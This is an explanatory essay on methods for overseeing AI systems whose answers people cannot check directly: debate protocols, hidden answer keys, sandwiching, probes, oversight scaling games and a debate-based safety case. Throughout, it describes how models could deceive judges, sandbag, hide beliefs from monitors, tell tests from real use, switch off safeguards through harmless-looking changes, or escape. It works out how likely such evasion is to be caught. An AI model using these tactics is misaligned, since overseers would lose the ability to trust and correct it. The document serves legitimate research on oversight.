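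The theory gives two guarantees. An honest prover with a stable argument can secure a positive reward against any estimator if it knows the answers to the argument's subclaims. And for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. Instability therefore makes the method less useful, because honest provers can't successfully defend some true conclusions, but it doesn't help dishonest provers defend false ones.

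Suppose developers train the two systems to an equilibrium, in which the prover's strategy is the best available given that the estimator will respond to it as well as it can. The prover then answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε, where ε is the size of the errors that the argument has to withstand. With ε at 1%, the prover would be right more than 96% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that if the systems can't produce suitable arguments, the prover's average payoff will fall below a known level. Developers could then see from the payoff that training had failed. An obfuscated argument should thus lower the number that developers watch, whereas in most of the methods examined so far a successful deception raises it.

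This warning depends on the human verdicts in the last round. If people consistently overrate claims written in a cheerful tone, a prover can steer the debate towards such claims. An estimator that gives accurate probabilities then loses when the person judges the final claim. If it predicts the person's error, it may lose by contradicting its own earlier estimates. The prover's payoff would look good even though its answers were wrong.

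Stability may also depend on facts that the protocol can't check. Five studies of valve failures are not independent evidence if they all use the manufacturer's data, and somebody has to know that they do. The guarantees hold only on average across questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real prover would have to break a 100-step argument down in stages.

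The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for building one needs the right answers. Ordinary training would have to find one without them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested this by training language models in the two roles with reinforcement learning. The models settled on crude strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or on equilibria that gave no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that even when rewards favour honesty at equilibrium, training may never reach that equilibrium. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it means the guarantee may not carry over to trained models.

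### Accepting a claim only after enough passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a review in which a person questions one AI, with no opponent. Only the results of specified checks count towards acceptance, though the AI's explanations can help the person decide what to ask next. One failed check ends the review with a rejection.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

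1 − c × (1 − q).

Each pass divides a running total, which starts at 1, by this number. If the person accepts a claim only when the total reaches 20, they have at most a 5% chance of accepting a false one, whatever the AI answers. This guarantee requires these chances to hold however the earlier conversation went, so it fails if the AI finds a way to confuse the person.

The method works well when an error anywhere is likely to affect any check. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying the tables of numbers A and B gives the table C. The person can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which is much less work than multiplying the full tables. If C is wrong, the check catches the error at least half the time, so a wrong C passes five such checks at most once in 32 attempts, or about 3%. The researchers' example also allows for human slips, using an assumed slip rate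 rather than tests on people. In that example, a wrong C passes 3.3% of the time with five checks and 6.2% of the time when the person multiplies the tables in full.

The errors here are independent by design, because the person draws a new random column every time. The AI can't prepare a wrong table that reliably passes, though it could if all the checkers used the same handbook.

Random checks work less well when an error affects only one small part. The researchers' other example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker appears in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of testing that requirement. An organiser who has a 90% chance of performing each check correctly needs 332 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would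 leave a 1% risk if the organiser's mistakes were independent. A correct schedule would also have little chance of passing all 332 checks if each mistake could cause a rejection.

The researchers also ran simulations in which one AI questioned another without specified checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended on 198 difficult science questions, and 9% when Sonnet knew it faced a smaller model. On harder questions from the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, where Sonnet answered honestly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones. An answer can therefore survive many questions without passing any check that could have exposed it as wrong.

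### Asking the systems to settle the dispute themselves

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from human mediation. Two AI systems that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step behind their disagreement. After each exchange, either system may keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they agree, the judge reviews the shared answer. If they don't, the judge gets a narrower dispute than in an ordinary debate.

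On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with debate. In one condition, the gain over debate was 27.5 percentage points. The set-up assumes that one of the two starting answers is right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have been right about as often as the debate judges.

The improvement may be weak evidence of how well the judge checks anything. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer both systems agree on, and show that accuracy then depends mainly on the systems and only weakly on the judge. When both systems settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge sees two capable experts agreeing and has no dispute to examine.

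The method also assumes that the systems are mostly honest. Jiang and colleagues accept that a dishonest system would threaten the method as much as it threatens debate. To mislead the judge, such a system would only have to persuade its partner, which is not rewarded for resisting. The method is useful against honest mistakes but offers weak protection against a system that has learned to deceive.

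### Leaving the steps to a computer

Formal proof in mathematics is the most complete version of William_S's proposal. Every statement is written in a precise grammar, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Tone and reputation don't affect the result, and the program can check a million steps as reliably as a hundred. An obfuscated argument fails this check because obfuscation works only when the judge can't check everything.

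*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) discusses a study in which language models graded proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The models were lenient and rewarded authoritative-looking notation over correctness, and changing their instructions didn't help. The essay argues that nobody should need to judge such proofs, because an AI can translate the theorem into formal language and write a proof that a program can check. A person still has to judge whether the formal theorem means the same as the original.

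That judgement covers a few lines instead of hundreds of pages, but it can still go wrong. Suppose a formal statement about the valve study reads "every result in list L is a pass". If L contains only the tests at 20 °C, the statement is true and its proof is valid, but the reader learns nothing about the failures at −20 °C. If L is empty by mistake, the statement is automatically true. The program will accept both proofs, and a reader who doesn't look up the definition of L will believe the valves are safe.

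### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

Every method in this section depends on how someone divides the question. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters divide a physics problem misleadingly and then make claims that were each true. They found that the honest debater did worse when it could only attack this division than when it also presented its own.

The risk assessment for the chemical site could fail in the same way. Suppose a major leak requires two valves to fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. The assessment multiplies these figures and reports a risk of 1 in 10,000. An engineer can check both figures against the maintenance records and find them correct. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are unrelated. If the same cold spell disables both valves, the real risk is close to 1 in 100, but no single maintenance record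 would show the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano's rules address this by letting debaters dispute whether the subclaims support the conclusion. An opponent could then ask why the assessment treats the valve failures as unrelated. However, the judge would have to decide a question about the whole argument, which again leaves more room for persuasion.

Some questions may not divide into checkable parts at all:

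- **Values.** Records can settle what a safer valve costs and how many leaks it would prevent, but not how much money the town should spend to prevent one.
- **Forecasts.** A judge can check the data behind a prediction about the next twenty years, but not whether those years will resemble the past.
- **Intentions.** Each change that an AI makes to a program may be harmless, while together they let the AI switch off a safeguard. Checking the changes one by one would miss the purpose they serve.

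Even so, dividing an argument into claims makes some failures much easier to see. If a judge wrongly accepts the claim that valve 17 passed at −20 °C, the claim stays in the record, and anyone can compare it with the table a year later without hearing the original argument. People can also go back and check for an invented quotation, a contradiction under cross-examination or an invalid step in a formal proof. Each takes little time to recheck, so an organisation could audit hundreds of them in the time it takes to review one complete report.

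Such an audit would not expose an obfuscated argument, because almost every step the auditor sampled would be correct. It would also miss a formal statement with the wrong meaning unless the auditor read the definitions. In the risk assessment, the auditor would confirm both valve figures and find no sign that the real risk was 100 times higher than stated.

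## Checks that do not depend on the judge's opinion

To discover that a judge was wrong, overseers need the right answer from a source that the argument the judge heard couldn't influence. If a risk assessment misled everyone who signed it, an auditor who rechecks its valve figures is still following the same argument. The judge's acceptance rate can't reveal the error either, because it rises both when answers get better and when they only get more convincing.

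### Questions with a hidden answer key

In the most direct check, the judge's ordinary work includes some questions whose answers the overseers already know. The overseers don't reveal which questions these are to the judge or the system, and they never let the known answers affect a reward. They then calculate the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers to these questions that the judge accepted.

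Suppose the judge sees 300 wrong answers and rejects every one. If its true false acceptance rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The overseers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if there are no false acceptances in n tests, the upper limit is about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without one would lower it to 0.1%. One false acceptance among the 300 would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

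Only wrong answers count towards the 300, so if the system is right 90% of the time, the overseers need to ask about 3,000 questions. They could write false answers themselves, but these may be easier to spot than errors that remain after training.

The limit applies only to questions like those in the test, and only if the system behaves the same way on them as it does elsewhere. Reusing an answer key can also make the results misleading. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a system, and the judge's actual false acceptance rate is 1% for each. Each version has a 4.9% chance of a clean result, so there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets one. If the team keeps that version because of its clean result, the team will think the judge is safer than it is. Testing the chosen version on fresh questions would avoid this.

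### Non-experts first, experts afterwards

Some tasks have no answer key, but experts can assess the results. Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed that researchers practise on such tasks by having people oversee models that know more than they do. This became an experimental design called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

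1. Non-experts use some method of oversight to get reliable answers from the model, without any help from experts.
2. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
3. Experts then examine the results.

Sandwiching experiments usually measure how far non-experts fall short of what expert supervision achieves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this measure to people who want software but can't fully specify or check it. Sandwiching can also show whether non-experts know when they have failed, which matters more for silent failure.

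Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first such experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant about specialised exam questions and about long stories that they had only five minutes to consult.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone (best method) | People with the model | Experts (earlier estimates) |
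|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Stories | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

The researchers also combined the participants' votes, weighted by confidence. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the questions about the stories. The participants learned the correct answer after every question, which is more help than real overseers would get. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their method was not strong enough for high-stakes use.

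A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 exam data and found that participants who had longer conversations with the model did worse. The researchers suspect that some of the original gain came from people answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything its overseers know.

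Sandwiching misses any error that also fools the experts. Engineers signed the chemical site's risk assessment, so a sandwiching experiment that used them as its experts would have recorded a success.

### Advocates for known falsehoods

An answer key shows how often the judge accepts the mistakes that a system happens to make. To test how well the judge resists deliberate attempts to mislead it, overseers can have a system argue for an answer they know is false, as debate experiments with assigned sides already do. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who worked on the story debates by Michael and colleagues, wants judges to stay undecided unless one side has given them fully satisfactory reasons. Under that rule, a judge who often fails to reach a verdict does little harm, and the main thing to measure is how many confident verdicts are wrong.

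*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) describes a careful version of the test with AI judges. The researchers choose a piece of work and decide in advance which requirements it fails. A model then writes eight introductions, each claiming that the work meets every requirement, and the researchers use the one that wins the most approval. The work itself never changes, so the judge is wrong whenever it accepts a failed requirement as met. In some tests, the researchers create false claims by changing one detail of a true claim, so that the judge cannot recognise them by their length or style.

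The result depends heavily on how many attempts the advocate gets. If each introduction has an independent 2% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one succeeds is 15% with eight attempts and 87% with 100. A false acceptance rate measured with one attempt is therefore a poor guide to training, in which a system makes many thousands. Researchers could repeat the test with more attempts to see how fast the rate rises, or train the advocate against a copy of the judge.

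Even then, the test gives only a lower bound on how well a model can argue for a falsehood. A model trained to be helpful may argue badly for one, and a model could also argue badly on purpose to seem harmless.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Overseers can also record the judge's verdicts and compare them with what happens. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports such a check on 50 completed A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the results and were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and even their confident predictions were right only 49.3% of the time. The practitioners shared the same mistakes, so the mistakes could be found only by checking the real results.

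Outcomes don't help if they come too late or are too rare. Suppose an AI estimates that a chemical site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major leak each year, but the real risk is 1 in 100. The site would probably still go ten years without a major leak. If the AI gave the same estimate for 100 similar sites, the chance of no major leak at any of them over five years would be 95% if the estimate was right, and less than 1% if the real risk was 1 in 100. Combining the sites' results would therefore reveal the error, though only after several leaks.

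Overseers can avoid the wait by using outcomes that are already known but that the system has not seen. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using research projects that finished after the system's training data ends. The system would predict or reproduce their conclusions, and the overseers could immediately compare its answers with the known results. This only works for research that people have managed to complete, which may be easier than the research they will want from a more capable system.

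### Evidence from inside the model

A system's internal computations may show when its statements differ from its beliefs. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a model to predict something about what the model is doing. They can also train a second model, an observer, to interpret the first. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests an observer in situations where an assistant's training conflicts with honesty. For example, the assistant may change its ethical judgement to please a user, give an answer it doesn't believe, or propose cheating on a programming task. None of the tests resembled the observer's own training.

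A method like this can detect lies but not sincere mistakes. The models that Wang trained on school arithmetic made fluent mistakes, and nothing suggests that they knew the right sums. If the model that wrote the risk assessment believes that valve failures are unrelated, its internal state will match its report. Researchers also need examples of lies to check that an observer works, and they can be sure that an example is a lie only if they know what the model believed. If they use the observer's readings as a reward, the model may learn to hide its beliefs from the observer, just as it learns to satisfy a judge.

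### From questions people can check to those they cannot

Each of these checks works best on questions whose answers someone can eventually verify. Suppose four fifths of the questions in real use resemble those in a hidden-key test, and the judge accepts 1% of false answers to them. Nobody can check the answers to the remaining fifth, so the judge could be accepting anywhere from none to all of the false ones. If false answers are equally common in both groups, the overall false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. Running more tests on the first group would hardly narrow that range.

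*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) tries to extend measurement to questions that no single expert can answer. It uses specialists who may not know the right option but can rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI chooses a wrong option, there is a one in three chance that the specialist ruled out that option. If the specialists rule out the AI's choice on 10% of the questions, the AI must be wrong on about 30% of them. The researchers can estimate the AI's accuracy on the whole set this way without knowing the right answers.

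However, specialists may rule out only the obviously wrong options. An AI that has learned to choose plausible falsehoods would then seldom pick one of those options, so its estimated accuracy would be too high.

### When the system pulls further ahead

A test can also become out of date because the system improves and its judge doesn't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how this affects oversight by having language models play four games. In each game, a player called the Guard tries to catch or stop a player called Houdini. The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the Guard's chance of winning is

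1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400)),

where E_H and E_G are the two players' scores in that game. For general ability, they used scores from a public site where visitors compare chatbots. On that scale, visitors would prefer a model with a 400-point lead about 91% of the time. The researchers then estimated how skill at each game changes with general ability, and calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap.

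| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but the rates aren't directly comparable because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. As the gap widens, the estimated success rate for debate falls toward the 50% expected from guessing.

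These figures already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of success, all four will succeed only 41% of the time. In games that favour Houdini, Engels and colleagues found it best to cross the whole gap in one step.

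More encouragingly, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge on the main set of debate questions, and more capable judges were right more often. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because their hidden faults worked more often, and a working fault was no harder to spot.

The percentages are rough estimates from simplified games. The researchers told the models to deceive but did not train them to. Chatbot ratings partly measure how pleasant an answer is. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, so the measure of success still relied on a judge's opinion. The study is better evidence that a method can work at one gap and fail at a larger one than of where any real method would fail.

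### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. The sketch that Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025 shows what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. It imagines an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, produces a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The sketch makes four claims:

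1. Training has made the AI good at debate, so that neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. An AI that is good at this game gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small during use, because the company keeps training the AI through debate.
4. The AI can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few wrong answers.

The claim that the AI has become good at debate depends on exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters have not avoided strategies that would earn more reward. A debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Overseers need to rule this out to know whether a judge has heard the best reply to a falsehood. One proposed test keeps one debater fixed and continues to train its opponent. If the opponent soon wins much more often, at least one debater had been underperforming.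 Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust exploration guarantees a major gap, since nobody knows how to obtain them.

A commenter on UK AISI's post about the sketch argued that this gap contains most of the alignment problem. If an AI knows a password that nobody would guess, training can't reward it for revealing the password unless it does so at least once. A guarantee that covered even this case would let people get the AI to tell them anything they could verify, and the commenter thought achieving this was almost as hard as aligning the AI.

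The claim that good debaters are mostly right depends on solving the problem of obfuscated arguments, for which the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, and on good human input. Since nobody can check the AI's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which human judges rule on every possible line of argument. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the process is mostly right. Random mistakes by the judges should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones won't.

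The sketch proposes gathering evidence from trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with the truth. It concedes that the results may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have unknown biases, and that it is unclear how low the error rate must be. The trials would also need debaters trained against these judges, because tests with untrained debaters would underestimate the false acceptance rate.

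In the comments on the post, one person worried that debaters would push judges towards questions people have never considered, where their judgement is unreliable. A defender of the sketch pointed out that people knew the speeds and distances at which Newton's physics had been tested long before they had a better theory. A debater could similarly argue that a question lies outside the range where human judgement has a good record, and the judge could decline to answer. The company would lose some useful answers, but it would be aware of the loss.

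Continued training supports the claim that the AI stays honest in use, because it can correct an AI that drifts away from what the judge rewards. It can't fix the judge's own mistakes, so hidden-key tests would have to continue for as long as the company uses the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life.

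### Whether silent errors stay small

The last of the four claims restricts the sketch to low-stakes settings. Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* defines these as settings where people care very little about any small number of decisions, because they can retrain a system before anything irreversible happens. Buhl and colleagues express this by requiring ρ × k to be small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most harm one decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining.

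This assumes that retraining removes the error. Suppose an AI produces two misleading research results a month, and each wastes a week of someone's time. If the company notices and retrains the AI after a month, it loses two weeks of work. But if the judge keeps accepting such results, each retraining rewards the AI for producing them, and after three years the company has lost 72 weeks, not counting later work that relied on the results. The loss from a silent error depends on how long it takes somebody to discover it, which may be much longer than the time between training runs.

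The sketch tries to stop errors from adding up. The reset between runs makes it harder for the AI to continue a plan, and a separate round of debates checks each finished paper. UK AISI acknowledges in its post that subtly misleading statements could still accumulate over a long time. In the discussion, one of the sketch's authors called the low-stakes claim its weakest part, partly because the AI might persuade people to relax the restrictions. To support the low-stakes claim, the company would need evidence that its staff keep to the rules when a persuasive system gives them reasons not to.

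*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* explains how small errors could combine into a large one. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong. The company will then use all ten to decide whether to release the system. That is a high-stakes decision the company may be unable to reverse, even though each paper may have been low-stakes on its own.

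### A system that recognises tests

The strongest objection to hidden keys, false advocacy and every other test of behaviour is that a system that can tell when it is being tested can pass by being honest only then. By 2026, there was good evidence that leading models could at least tell when they were being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models did much better than chance, and newer ones generally did better than older ones. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

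A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link awareness to inflated safety scores. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) mentions other work in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested barely changed its answers. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a test is working.

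The hidden-key arithmetic shows how reliably a system would have to recognise tests to avoid being caught. Suppose it fools the judge on 20% of the questions it takes for real use and is honest whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will fool the judge on 2% of them, and its chance of getting through 300 tests without being caught is only 0.2%. If it recognises 99%, that chance rises to 55%. A cautious system could improve its odds by lying only when it was confident it wasn't being tested, but it would then also lie less often in real use. Making tests hard to distinguish from real use therefore has some value even if the system sometimes guesses correctly.

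The overseers' best way to keep the system from recognising test questions is to choose them after it has answered. They let the system do its ordinary work, pick a random sample of the answers that the judge accepted, and pay for whatever research is needed to find out which were right. This method works only on questions that somebody can settle, so the system could still learn which kinds of question people never manage to check and mislead the judge only on those.
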